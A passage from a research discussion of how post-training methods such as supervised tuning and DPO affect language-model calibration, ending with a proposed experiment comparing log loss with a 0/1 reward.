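The comparisons are between versions of the same model, but these versions differ in more than the scoring rule. Post-training introduces new text and a chat format, and developers set the strength of training separately for each method. The DPO version of Mistral-7B had also received more training than the supervised version. Perhaps the supervised stage preserved calibration because it changed the model's factual answers very little. To check this, researchers could continue supervised training on the preferred replies alone until the model's KL divergence from its starting point matched that of the DPO version.

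Proper scores and calibration are not strictly linked. Supervised tuning with log loss made calibration worse in the 2023 study, and Jiang and colleagues found a slightly lower ECE after tuning with a margin loss than with log loss. A proper score rewards calibration on the examples it covers, but a model can fail to learn it or carry it over to new questions. Training with an improper score can also leave a model calibrated if the training is brief or happens to correct an earlier error.

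A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one base model on the same questions and answer key. One copy would minimise log loss on the correct letter, and the other would choose a letter and receive a reward of 1 if it was right. Both would make one pass through the questions under the same KL penalty. If the scoring rule is responsible, the first copy should stay calibrated on new questions and the second should become overconfident, although neither would have learned anything about how confident people are.
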